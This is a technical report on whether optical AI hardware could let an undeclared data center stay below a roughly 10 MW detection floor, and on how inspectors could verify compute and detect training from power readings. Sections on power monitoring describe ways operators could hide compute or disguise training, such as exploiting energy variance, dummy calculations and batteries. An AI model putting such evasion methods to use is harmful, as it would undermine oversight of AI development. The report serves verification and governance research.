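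In the same paper, Liang and colleagues project 500 TOPS/W for a version with 1,024 lasers and 1,024 copies. At the proposed clock rate of 25 billion values per second, that machine would be more than a million times as fast as the prototype. They note that so many copies could let light leak between neighboring beams and would need better lenses. The panel takes about 10 milliseconds to load new weights. That is acceptable for the small, fixed models they intend for cars and drones, but a large language model would need many panels or very long runs between weight changes.

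The highest estimate for a chip that exists is 26.7 TOPS/W, from *Microrings as programmable temporal kernels enabling photonic AI beyond 100 Gbaud* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Light stays briefly in a ring-shaped waveguide, so when inputs arrive fast enough, each one overlaps with those before it. This lets a single ring combine five successive inputs, where earlier designs used a ring for one multiplication at a time. The chip was tested in a small network that used 32 rings as its first layer and ran the remaining layers on a digital computer. The network identified items of clothing in 500 test images with 89.2% accuracy.

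Two things inflate the 26.7 TOPS/W figure, and one is how the researchers count operations. They credit a ring with 40 operations per input: five multiplications and five additions, doubled because light waves carry complex numbers, and doubled again because the ring has two outputs. All 40 depend mainly on one adjustable setting, the ring's resonance frequency. A conventional digital network would not use complex numbers, and without the two doublings the efficiency would be 6.7 TOPS/W (calculated for this reference). That is still better than an H100, though for a far more restricted kind of arithmetic.

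The power figure of 4.5 watts is a sum over components, not a meter reading. It includes heaters, lasers, modulators, detectors and converters, but not the optical amplifier, the chip's temperature control or the digital layers. The laboratory experiment used a signal generator and an oscilloscope in place of the converters. It also used one tunable laser and one modulator, while the power estimate assumes eight of each, so the full system apparently never ran at its stated speed of 120.8 trillion operations per second.

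Microsoft's analog optical computer is designed to avoid most conversions between analog and digital signals. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the signal loops through optics and analog electronics about every 20 nanoseconds until it settles, and an ADC reads only the final result. This suits equilibrium models, which apply the same layer repeatedly until the output stops changing, but ordinary language models don't work this way. The prototype, with 16 light sources and 256 weights, classified small images and reproduced simple curves.

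For a future machine with 100 million weights, Kalinin and colleagues project power use of 800 watts and an efficiency of 500 TOPS/W, compared with up to 4.5 TOPS/W for the latest GPUs on 8-bit numbers without sparsity. The projection assumes 25 optical modules, but the paper also says that a model of this size would need 50 unless one module can handle both positive and negative weights. If doubling the modules also doubled the power, the efficiency would be 250 TOPS/W, still more than 50 times the GPU figure (both calculated for this reference). However, the largest matrix the prototype handles in one step is about 400,000 times smaller than the one in the projection.

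### Lumai's Iris servers

Lumai's Iris Nova server is the commercial machine closest to the hidden cluster in question. Lumai's *Designed for the Inference Era* says Nova runs Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in real time and is available for evaluation in data centers. These models are hundreds of times larger than the networks in the laboratory experiments, so Nova is good evidence that a server that does arithmetic optically can run a useful language model.

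It is much weaker evidence about energy. The launch announcement, GoPhotonics' *Lumai Unveils World’s First Optical Computing System for Real-Time, Billion-Parameter LLM Inference*, advertises up to 90% lower energy consumption than conventional architectures, which would mean r = 10. Lumai's *The Power Of Optical Compute* says the optical multiplier processes data "90% more efficiently". Taken literally, this means 1.9 times as much work per joule, though Lumai probably means the tenfold saving. The company's product pages do not specify the GPU, model, prompt length or batch size behind the claim, and give no power draw for Nova.

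Harold reports in *Lumai's free-space bet on optical inference* that Lumai is aiming at prefill first, where a tenfold saving is conceivable. A saving that large is not conceivable in decode as long as the machine reads weights and caches from ordinary memory. OptiDecode, which Lumai helped to design, saved far less even in simulations.

Lumai's figure of 100 TOPS/W, or 10^18 operations per second within 10 kilowatts, is for the next servers in the series, Iris Aura and Iris Tetra. That would be 36 times the 8-bit efficiency of an H100 chip and 22 times that of the newest GPUs in Kalinin and colleagues' comparison. Lumai describes the precision as equivalent to 4-bit or 8-bit integers. If the figure is for 4-bit operations, the advantage would be about half as large against GPUs that process 4-bit numbers twice as fast as 8-bit ones.

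Lumai expects such gains because its matrix is 2,048 numbers wide, which spreads the converters' energy use over many multiplications. This width doesn't reduce the energy used by the memory or by the digital processor, which Lumai says "delivers on everything else".

There appears to be no public measurement of the electricity Nova uses per token. ARIA, a British government-backed research agency that partners with Lumai, does not seem to have released energy results for the machine. In Lumai's *A first for optical compute running billion parameter LLMs in real time*, ARIA program director Suraj Bramhavar endorses the research direction, saying that optical processors "could provide one such pathway" beyond today's hardware.

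### Q.ANT's processors

Unlike Lumai, the Stuttgart company Q.ANT has published both the speed and the power of its hardware. Q.ANT (2026) lists 8 billion operations per second and 150 watts for its second-generation processor, a card that plugs into an ordinary server. This works out at 0.00005 TOPS/W. Matching the speed of one H100 would take about 124,000 cards, which would draw 18.5 MW (calculated for this reference). The servers holding the cards would draw additional power.

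Yet Q.ANT's *NPS Gen2* (2026), a brochure for the same server, advertises up to 30 times higher energy efficiency and 50 times higher performance "per application". Both statements can be true only if one optical operation replaces many digital ones. The processor can compute some non-linear functions directly, where a digital chip would need several steps. But for the server to be 30 times as efficient as an H100, each optical operation would have to replace about 560,000 digital ones. The brochure's claim may rest on a comparison with much slower hardware or on a specialized task, and it doesn't show how efficiently the server would run language-model inference.

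Q.ANT's machines are nevertheless in use outside its laboratory. In May 2026, after installations at two European supercomputing centers, Q.ANT announced an agreement with the cloud company IONOS to install its servers, which it presents as co-processors for GPUs. Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware*, a company press release from June, reports that the second-generation processor ran a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images. The German research ministry is also paying about 4.3 million euros for a test system that Q.ANT built, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), whose researchers study how to divide calculations between different types of hardware.

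In November 2026, Q.ANT paired a newer version of the processor, the NPU Gen 2+, with an AMD GPU to run a language model. According to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*, the optical chip replaced an attention layer with discrete Fourier transforms, which break a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. Light can do this in a single pass.

Q.ANT says that optics could lower energy use, but its announcement includes no figures for the demonstration. Replacing attention changes the model, so the saving would be harder to measure than usual. A fair test would compare the hybrid with an ordinary model that gives equally good answers, not just with the original model. Q.ANT plans to sell systems that combine both versions of its processor in the second half of 2027.

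### Measured, modelled and promised efficiency

The table separates figures for existing hardware from estimates for prototypes and forecasts for larger or later machines. All values are in TOPS/W, and a dash means there is no figure. Number formats differ between rows. The first column of values gives manufacturers' peak ratings, because no operator has published an independent meter reading.

| Machine | What it ran | Measured or rated | Modelled for the prototype | Promised for later machines |
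|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, for comparison | Large language models | 1.4 for the chip, about 1 with server | – | – |
| Lightmatter | ResNet, BERT, Atari games | 0.82 | – | – |
| Meyer and colleagues, rack system | Digits, small photographs | – | 0.022 | – |
| Liang and colleagues, free space | Digits, one layer of a car classifier | – | About 3 | 500 |
| Liu, Xu and colleagues, microrings | Clothing images | – | 26.7 | 152.8 |
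| Kalinin and colleagues, Microsoft | Small images, simple curves | – | – | 500 |
| Lumai, Iris | Llama 8B and 70B | – | – | 100 |
| Q.ANT, second generation | Diffusion model, recurrent network | 0.00005 | – | "Up to 30x" efficiency, no TOPS/W |

The best optical rating for existing hardware is slightly below the H100's, and Iris Nova, the machine with the most relevant workload, has no rating. Claims that r is well above 1 therefore still depend on calculations and company targets. The forecasts are for much larger machines, so the current ratings don't refute them.

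### Why peak TOPS/W overstates the saving

Suppose Lumai's figure of 100 TOPS/W applied to an accelerator that could replace the GPU in an H100 server. At the H100's 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, the accelerator would draw 20 watts instead of 700, or 35 times less. But the host processors, networking and fans would still draw 300 watts, so the total would fall from 1,000 watts to 320, and r would be 3.1.

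The GPU's 700 watts also power its memory and the movement of data around the chip. If the optical machine still needed 150 watts for those, the total would be 470 watts and r would be 2.1. A host computer could perhaps serve several accelerators, and with a tenth of the host power per accelerator, the total would be 200 watts and r would be 5 (all figures here were calculated for this reference).

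Lumai's 10-kilowatt power budget may well cover the whole server, in which case this objection wouldn't apply. It would still be difficult to keep such a fast machine busy. Suppose its memory delivered 10 terabytes per second, about three times as fast as an H100's, and each weight took up one byte. To perform 10^18 operations per second, the machine would have to use each weight for 50,000 tokens before loading the next. A single prompt of 4,000 tokens would keep it busy only 8% of the time. If it drew its full 10 kilowatts throughout, it would average 8 TOPS/W instead of 100.

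Processing 13 such prompts together would solve the problem in prefill. In decode, the machine would need 50,000 simultaneous requests, or enough optical hardware to keep the weights in place. GPUs also fall far below their peak when memory access limits them, so a fair comparison would assume that both machines are partly idle.

Measuring joules per token at the wall socket would avoid most of these problems. This includes the energy used by memory, host computers and power supplies, even while idle, and doesn't depend on how anyone counts operations. Researchers routinely measure energy per token on GPUs. A fair comparison with an optical server would have to use the same model, answer quality, prompt lengths and batch size. It would also have to report prefill and decode separately, because a combined figure can show a large saving even when only one of them uses less energy.

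## How much optical computing would fit below 10 megawatts

A data center is hard to recognize from outside if it draws less power than the detection floor, which Koopmanschap and Barten put at about 10 MW. How much computing fits below the floor depends on the saving factor r:

capacity below the floor (H100-equivalents) = floor (kilowatts) × r.

The formula assumes that an H100 draws 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server's power. A facility full of H100s has an r of 1, so 10 MW can power 10,000 of them. This calculation and all figures below without a cited source are this report's own.

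### Capacity at different saving factors

| r | Where the value comes from | H100-equivalents below 10 MW | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Lightmatter's server, from rated speed and power | 4,000 | 4 × 10^18 |
| 1 | H100s | 10,000 | 10^19 |
| 1.3 | OptiDecode against a GPU's rated power, decode attention only | 13,000 | 1.3 × 10^19 |
| 1.8 | OptiDecode against a GPU's measured power, decode attention only | 18,000 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
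| 10 | Lumai's advertised 90% saving | 100,000 | 10^20 |
| 100 | Hypothetical extreme | 1,000,000 | 10^21 |

The last two rows describe very large facilities. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. A report listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia at 7% of Colossus 2, or about 105,000 H100s. A 10 MW site would roughly match the Huawei data center with r = 10 and have two thirds of the capacity of Colossus 2 with r = 100.

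The OptiDecode rows are generous estimates because the design saves energy only on attention during decode. When OPT-175B handles one request with 32,000 earlier tokens at 8 bits per number, the weights fill 175 gigabytes and the cache fills 77, so attention accounts for about 31% of the memory traffic. If it also takes 31% of the energy, OptiDecode's r for the whole model is about 1.1. With 32 such requests at once, the caches make up 93% of the traffic and r is between 1.3 and 1.7. The two rows are therefore realistic only for a site that processes many long texts at the same time.

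### Which proposed limits fall below the floor

The next table gives the power that a facility would draw if it ran exactly at one of the proposed rate limits.

| Rate limit | GPUs (r = 1) | r = 1.8 | r = 10 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s (Scher and colleagues, monitoring) | 16 kW | 9 kW | 1.6 kW | 0.16 kW |
| 10^17 FLOP/s (Miotti and colleagues, license) | 100 kW | 56 kW | 10 kW | 1 kW |
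| 10^18 FLOP/s (Aguirre, license) | 1 MW | 560 kW | 100 kW | 10 kW |
| 10^19 FLOP/s (Miotti and colleagues, ban) | 10 MW | 5.6 MW | 1 MW | 100 kW |
| 10^20 FLOP/s (Aguirre, ban) | 100 MW | 56 MW | 10 MW | 1 MW |

Even with GPUs, a site at any of the three lowest limits would draw less than 10 MW. Sixteen H100s, the draft treaty's limit, draw about as much power as 15 American homes, so inspectors could not enforce that limit from power or heat whatever hardware a violator used. Optics could still make sites at these levels harder to pick out in electricity records. With r = 10, a site at 10^18 FLOP/s would draw 100 kW, like a typical mid-size business, instead of 1 MW, like a large hotel or hospital, and there are far more mid-size businesses.

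At 1 kW per H100, GPUs running at the limit of 10^19 FLOP/s need 10 MW, which is right at the floor, so small corrections determine whether they fall above or below it. Counting the whole facility raises the figure to about 1.75 kW per H100. The GPUs then need 17.5 MW, while an optical facility with r = 1.8 needs 9.7 MW for the same computing rate. This is the only limit where a saving as small as OptiDecode's might matter.

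At 10^20 FLOP/s, a GPU facility draws at least 100 MW, about the size at which researchers can find unknown data centers using public sources. Doing the same computing on 10 MW would require an r of 10, or 17.5 if each H100 needs 1.75 kW. No optical machine with a published power rating comes close to either value, so an optical facility could not reach Aguirre's upper limit within 10 MW unless Lumai's claim holds for a whole data center.

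### Other detection floors

There is little evidence for a floor of 10 MW, so the calculation is worth repeating for 5 and 20 MW. Cooling towers, the most distinctive equipment, start to make economic sense at 5 to 10 MW, so 5 MW is about the lowest power at which a site would have them. A floor of 20 MW allows for large sites with less conspicuous cooling.

| r | H100-equivalents below 5 MW | H100-equivalents below 20 MW |
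|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 1.3 | 6,500 | 26,000 |
| 1.8 | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| 100 | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |

If the detection floor is 5 MW, an optical facility needs an r of 2 to run at 10^19 FLOP/s unnoticed and an r of 20 to run at 10^20 FLOP/s. If the floor is 20 MW, GPUs can already run at 10^19 FLOP/s unnoticed, and an optical facility needs an r of 5 to run at 10^20 FLOP/s.

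The two floors differ by a factor of four, which is more than OptiDecode would save even on the most favorable comparison. For machines with savings that small, a better estimate of the floor would help inspectors more than a better estimate of r. If the real floor for unknown sites is closer to 100 MW, as Epoch AI's experience suggests, GPUs could already reach all the proposed limits at or below that power, and optics would only widen an existing gap. Optics matter most if inspectors can reliably find sites of about 10 MW and the limit is somewhat higher than what GPUs can compute with that power.

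### Comparison with ordinary chip progress

GPUs also become more efficient every year, so any value of r corresponds to a number of years of ordinary progress. Scher and Thiergart assume that efficiency grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, which is probably too high. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives 1.6 as the growth in performance per chip, part of which comes from chips that draw more power. It gives about 40% a year for energy efficiency, but also a doubling time of 2.7 years, or only 29% a year. It also reports that Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which is growth of about 32% a year.

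*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a study of the costs of storing and regenerating AI content, divided the rated power of Nvidia's data center chips by their speed. The energy for a trillion 16-bit operations fell by about 31% a year, so efficiency grew by a factor of 1.45 a year. Most of that gain came between 2016 and 2020, when the energy fell 11-fold, from 14.14 to 1.28 joules. It then fell less than threefold by 2024, to 0.44 joules. Efficiency grew faster, by a factor of 1.7 a year, when measured with the shortest number format each chip supports. That faster growth is unlikely to continue, because common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

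The table shows how many years of progress each saving factor is worth.

| r | At 1.3 times a year | At 1.4 times a year | At 1.6 times a year | At 1.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 6.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 17.6 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 8.7 |

If chips improve 40% a year, OptiDecode's best case equals 21 months of progress and Lumai's claim equals nearly seven years. Monitoring agencies have to cope with two years of chip progress anyway. A single product that delivered seven years of progress at once would be much harder to cope with, especially if the agency learned of it late.

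Gains from optics would multiply with gains in GPU efficiency. If GPUs' energy efficiency has improved by 40% a year since the H100 came out in 2022, about 38,000 H100-equivalents of the newest GPUs fit below 10 MW. Optics would then need an r of only 2.6 relative to these newer GPUs to fit 10^20 FLOP/s below 10 MW. On the same trend, GPUs would do this without optics in about 2029, or around 2031 at 30% a year. Aguirre's limit would therefore face this problem even without optics, but a successful optical processor would bring it sooner.

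An optical machine's advantage also shrinks if GPUs improve and it does not. Suppose Lumai's hardware were ten times as efficient as today's GPUs and did not change for three years. If GPU efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, r would fall to 3.6. Optical machines would probably improve too, partly because their converters, memory and host computers are electronic.

Electronic chips with unusual designs can also be more energy-efficient than the trend predicts. Patel and Singh list IBM's NorthPole, which keeps memory close to its arithmetic units, as up to five times as energy-efficient as an H100 on vision tasks. If that held for a whole facility, 10 MW could power the image-recognition work of 50,000 H100s. An inspector who assumed the site used GPUs would underestimate its computing capacity too, even though it had no optical processors.

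But operations per joule are a poor guide to progress in decode. In measurements by Bagchi and colleagues, the A100, H200 and B200 used almost the same energy for attention over a long text, even though operations per joule had almost tripled in four years. If OptiDecode really used 1.8 times less energy, it would achieve a saving that the newer GPUs did not. The energy used for decode has fallen in other ways, mainly through larger batches and smaller caches.

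### Rated speed and useful work

So far, r has meant a saving on the same useful work. A limit in FLOP/s is based on the number of operations instead, and for optical machines the two measures can differ greatly.

OptiDecode is an extreme example, because it recomputes keys and values instead of reading them from memory. For OPT-175B, this takes about 600 million operations per earlier token and layer, and the machine processes a token every 1.54 nanoseconds. It therefore performs about 4 × 10^17 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, equivalent to 200 H100s. Its energy per token divided by 1.54 nanoseconds gives a power draw of about 2.2 kW. The Blackwell Ultra chip in the comparison draws 1.4 kW but takes twice as long to do the same work.

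About 4,600 such machines would fit below 10 MW, not counting the power for cooling and the rest of the servers. They would perform as many operations as more than 900,000 H100s, which is nine times Aguirre's upper limit, but the GPUs needed to do the same useful work would draw 13 MW. The two measures differ so much because nearly all the extra operations are ones that a GPU doesn't need to perform.

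Lumai is targeting 10^18 operations per second within 10 kW. After the draft treaty's correction for short numbers, that equals about 500 H100s if the operations use 8-bit numbers and about 250 if they use 4-bit numbers. At that efficiency, a cluster at 10^20 FLOP/s would draw 2 to 4 MW, well below the 10 MW floor.

Because memory limits decode, a cap on operations would overstate the danger of such a cluster for most inference. Even among electronic chips, operations per second don't measure inference capacity well. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An agreement meant to restrain inference would need a measure that includes memory. Otherwise, the estimate of what fits below 10 MW could be too high or too low.

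### Sites that still need GPUs

Lumai proposes using its accelerators either on their own or for prefill alongside chips optimized for decode. In a mixed site, the decode hardware can account for most of the power draw.

In the earlier example of a 4,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, prefill and decode each take about half of a GPU's energy. If optics cut the energy for prefill to a tenth and GPUs handle decode, r is 1.8 for the whole site. Below 10 MW, the site could do the work of 18,000 H100s, compared with 100,000 if the energy for decode also fell to a tenth. The GPUs would draw 9.1 of the 10 MW. Cutting the energy for prefill to a hundredth would allow the site to do the work of only about 20,000 H100s.

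Other workloads give very different results:

| Prompt and answer | Share of GPU energy in prefill | r if prefill becomes 10 times cheaper | H100-equivalents below 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 and 50 tokens | 91% | 5.6 | 56,000 |
| 4,000 and 500 tokens | about 50% | 1.8 | 18,000 |
| 500 and 4,000 tokens | 2% | 1.02 | 10,200 |

The first row might describe a service that sorts documents or extracts facts from them, and the last row a reasoning model that writes long chains of thought. Extra computing at run time makes models more capable mostly through long outputs, so optical prefill saves least on the kind of inference that most worries governance researchers.

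Better electronics could change this. Memory-focused chips that used a fifth of the energy for decode would raise r in the middle row from 1.8 to 6.7. Most of that increase would come from electronic hardware, but the site would be just as hard to detect as if all its savings were optical.

The rest of the data center also limits how much power optical accelerators could save. Epoch AI estimates that for each watt the GPUs use in a modern AI data center, the rest of the servers use another 0.53 watts. Network switches and other computing equipment add 14% to the servers' total, and cooling and electrical losses add 40% to the combined total. The GPUs therefore use about 41% of the facility's power. Replacing them with accelerators that used no energy would cut the facility's power use by a factor of 2.3, if cooling shrank in proportion.

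An r of 10 would thus also require the other equipment to shrink by a factor of more than four for the same work. This could happen if one optical machine replaced hundreds of GPUs, since it would need fewer host computers and network links, but not if each optical card replaced a single GPU. How much optical computing would fit below 10 megawatts therefore depends heavily on whether Lumai's 90% applies to the accelerator, the server or the building.

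### More computing instead of less power

Greater efficiency doesn't necessarily reduce power use, because operators may run more machines with the power they save, which economists call a rebound effect. If optical data centers grew until they drew as much power as GPU data centers, inspectors could find them just as easily.

So far, AI's power use has grown even as its chips have become more efficient. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. With efficiency improving by 40% a year, the power those chips need still grows about 1.8-fold. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for the power capacity of a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Efficiency gains make a model of a given ability much cheaper to train and run, but larger models and growing demand outweigh the savings, as Ostrovsky (2026)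 explains in *What you need to know about AI energy use*.

Lumai markets its hardware on the same basis. Burr's article in Computer Weekly's *Photonics* presents lower heat as a way to run more inference on the same power supply, which matters to data centers that can't get a larger grid connection. A cloud company that bought optical servers for this reason would draw as much power as before.

The rebound effect is good evidence about commercial data centers, most of which have no reason to stay small. It is much weaker evidence about an undeclared cluster, because the owner would have to keep its power below the 10 MW floor whatever the hardware. Better efficiency would allow more computing at that power. The tables above already assume that the owner uses the whole saving for more computing, so a rebound doesn't reduce the capacity that fits below 10 MW. It does make ordinary operators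 less likely to fall below the floor by accident.

Cost could limit the growth before power did. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs about $30 billion per gigawatt, or $300 million for 10 MW, including roughly $200 million for computing equipment. The cost of AI chips per watt has stayed nearly flat across generations, so a site's power has also been a rough guide to its cost. Optical hardware could make that guide unreliable. With r = 10 and the same price per unit of computing as GPUs, the equipment for a 10 MW site would cost about $2 billion. A state could afford that, but few other violators could. Lumai's *The future of AI acceleration* claims a tenth of the usual total cost of ownership. If that reduction applied to the purchase price, the equipment would again cost around $200 million.

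### Floor space and cooling

Optical machines might be bulkier than GPUs, since free-space designs need room for lenses and beams. They might also need steadier temperatures, because waveguides are sensitive to heat. Either could make an optical cluster more conspicuous than its power use alone would make it.

Lumai's description does little to support this idea. The company says its next servers will fit conventional racks and use air cooling. A thousand servers of 10 kW each would draw 10 MW. If each filled a rack, and a rack took up 2.5 square meters including its share of the aisles, they would need 2,500 square meters, compared with about 2,000 for a 10 MW GPU data center.

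Designs that keep a whole model in the optics would need more hardware, but not an enormous building. Holding LLaMA-3 70B takes about 16,700 tiles of OptiDecode's size. If each tile, with its lenses and detectors, filled ten liters, which is a guess, all of them would fit into about 120 racks on 300 square meters. For the same computing capacity, an optical cluster with r = 10 would need a larger building than a GPU cluster only if it took up more than ten times as much space per watt.

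A larger building would not help inspectors much to identify a data center. Warehouses and shops are often bigger than 2,000 square meters, and analysts recognize data centers mainly by their cooling equipment, which depends on how much heat the computers produce.

Stricter temperature control would use more power. If an optical site needed twice the usual 0.4 watts for cooling and electrical losses per watt of computing equipment, an r of 10 would fall to 7.8, and 78,000 H100-equivalents would fit below 10 MW instead of 100,000. An r of 1.3 would fall to 1.0, which would eliminate the saving. Tight temperature limits are therefore a serious objection only when the optical saving is small.

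Cooling may be a bigger problem for chips that guide light through silicon than for free-space machines, because a site using these chips would also have to remove heat from the circuits that tune each weight.

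## What power readings show inside a declared data center

Inspectors know where a declared data center is and can put their own meters on its supply cables. They still need to learn how much computing the site does and whether that computing is training or inference.

### Energy as an upper limit on computing

Metered energy limits a facility's total operations in the same way that power limits its speed:

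maximum operations = joules used × operations per joule of the most efficient hardware on site.

A site that draws 10 MW for 30 days uses 2.6 × 10^13 joules. The table, calculated for this report, shows how the limit depends on the hardware.

| Most efficient hardware on site | Operations per joule | Maximum operations in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100s with their servers | 10^12 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Optical machines that meet Lumai's target | 10^14 | 2.6 × 10^27 |

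If the site has only H100s, the meter reading proves that it stayed below 10^27 FLOP, the total at which Aguirre and Miotti and colleagues would ban training. If the owner secretly replaced the H100s with optical machines that drew the same power, the reading would stay the same, but the most computation the site could have done would rise a hundredfold, to above 10^27 FLOP. Even halved to correct for 8-bit numbers, that maximum would be 1.3 × 10^27. A meter reading is therefore of little use unless the verifier knows what hardware is installed.

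Replacing a small part of the hardware could greatly increase a site's computing with little change in its power draw. One 10-kilowatt server that met Lumai's target would add 0.1% to the power draw of a 10-megawatt site and 10% to its computing. Ten would add 1% to the power draw and double the computing, or increase it by 50% after the correction for 8-bit numbers (all calculated for this reference). A very precise meter might register the extra 1%, but inspectors would struggle to interpret it because the energy GPUs need for a given amount of work varies by much more than that.

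### How much work a power reading can hide

Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured this variation on Nvidia's A100 in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). Multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation, or 0.5 to 0.9 × 10^12 operations per joule. Most of the difference came from the values being multiplied. Multiplying zeros, for example, takes less energy because fewer transistors switch. Across all the number formats they tested, the energy per operation varied by a factor of 25.

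A dishonest operator can exploit this range. The verifier has to accept any total that the declared work could honestly have used, so the operator can run that work in its cheapest form and spend the difference on something else:

hidden operations = (declared operations × range in energy per operation + range in idle energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation.

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, the hidden operations total 1.16 times what the A100 could do at full 16-bit speed in the same period. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes faster. This is a cautious upper limit that real schedules may not reach, but in a test, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without changing the total energy.

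The worst-case limit falls to 0.34 if the verifier also reruns the declared work on its own chips to measure its energy use. It falls to 0.071 if the hidden work must be a realistic piece of a language model instead of multiplications by zero, and to 0.059 with a tighter estimate of idle power. The rerun helps only if the verifier also knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, but Kimpson and colleagues say no method for learning this is ready to use.

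All these limits assume that the hidden work runs on the same GPU. In the worst case, about 184 watts per A100 are unexplained. With that much power, an undeclared optical machine that met Lumai's target could perform as many operations as 59 A100s at full 16-bit speed. Even with every extra check, about 46 watts would remain unexplained, enough for the operations of 15 A100s (all calculated for this reference). The checks work well against hidden GPU computing, but they can't compensate for failing to find a much more efficient machine on the same power supply.

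### The rhythm of training

Changes in power over time can also show what kind of work GPUs are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time, then pause to exchange results before the next step, so their power rises and falls together. Inference servers mostly answer separate requests, so their load follows demand instead of a shared cycle. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that inference may involve smaller groups of synchronized servers, which would make the swings smaller.

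Power swings during training are large enough to worry electricity companies. In a year of grid measurements, the US utility Dominion found a cycle that repeated every 2.5 seconds and at first mistook it for a stability problem, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026). *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters may shed 80% to 95% of their load within a fraction of a second at the end of a training step. An H100 draws about 100 watts when idle and 700 at full load. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates from this that the power draw of 100,000 H100s running in sync could swing by 66.7 MW.

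Not every training run shows such a fast cycle. The power record in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) shows GPU power staying steady during training and dropping only when the system paused to save a copy of the model. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) recorded the same kind of drop during training of the small model GPT-2, with the current falling from near its peak to almost nothing within milliseconds.

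Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter for a whole facility could detect the rhythm of AI training in its power use. Their program tracks a cycle that repeats roughly once per second, even when the pace varies. In simulations, it recognized at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter has to take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second, so ordinary billing data would not work.

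The program also detected most attempts to disguise training. The most effective method was varying the amount of computing in each step. At its strongest, this hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but the program still detected 87% of these runs over a full day. In small experiments, the disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model equally well.

These results depend on simulated power data. The training part of the simulation follows published measurements, but the researchers built the inference part themselves and did not check it against a real site. They also warn that some inference, such as large batch jobs or servers that only run prefill, could look like training.

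A site with a steady load may still be training, because even honest operators have reasons to smooth their power. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that the utility Southern Company limits how strongly a facility's load may swing at these frequencies. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that runs meaningless calculations on GPUs during pauses in training, which completely removed the pulses from the power draw. Batteries could also hide the pulses, but an inspector could counter this by placing a meter between the batteries and the chips.

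### Readings from a single chip

A sensor on one chip's power cable gives much more detail. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A program trained on the recordings distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

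The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in current when the chip updated the model's weights. The current dips because memory speed limits this step. The hardest disguise to detect mixed small weight updates with a lot of inference. The program catches it an estimated 48% to 88% of the time (a 95% uncertainty range), and at least 98% of the time with an added rule that looks for the dip. The four disguises in the tests slowed training by 28% to 69%.

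The alternative is to learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on an H200 with a small language model. The program learned only from recordings of inference and idling, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including disguised training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

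The method needs recordings that cover every kind of permitted work and contain no training. When Kimpson left prefill out, the program flagged all prefill as suspicious, an error the verifier would notice. A worse error occurred when about 90 seconds of training got in among the 28 minutes of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold. The program then missed one kind of disguised training completely, and nothing indicated a problem. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and later test the monitor with training they had arranged themselves.

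*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that training and inference will become harder to tell apart as their computations grow more alike. Knowing that a site is not training is also not enough to verify an agreement that limits inference.

### What optics would do to the pattern

None of these studies included an optical processor, and nobody appears to have published measurements of how an optical machine's power draw changes while it runs a language model. An optical processor's effect on power readings can therefore only be estimated from its components.

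Lasers and heaters draw steady power, so they would make the swings a smaller share of total power. In the chip that Chaudhury and colleagues built, they account for 29% of the power. If everything else dropped by 30% during each pause, as in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, the total would drop by 21%. In OptiDecode, the laser takes less than 3% of the energy, so the drop would stay close to 30%. The converters matter more because, together with the amplifiers, they take 67% of OptiDecode's energy. If those components also drew constant power, the drop would shrink to 9% (all calculated for this reference).

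Even a 9% drop might be easy to detect. Software that detects periodic changes in power ignores the constant part of the load, so steady lasers don't hide a cycle in the electronics. Low total power could hide the cycle better. If an optical cluster needed a tenth of the power for the same work, its swings would also be about a tenth as large in watts, and a building full of GPUs on the same meter could mask them.

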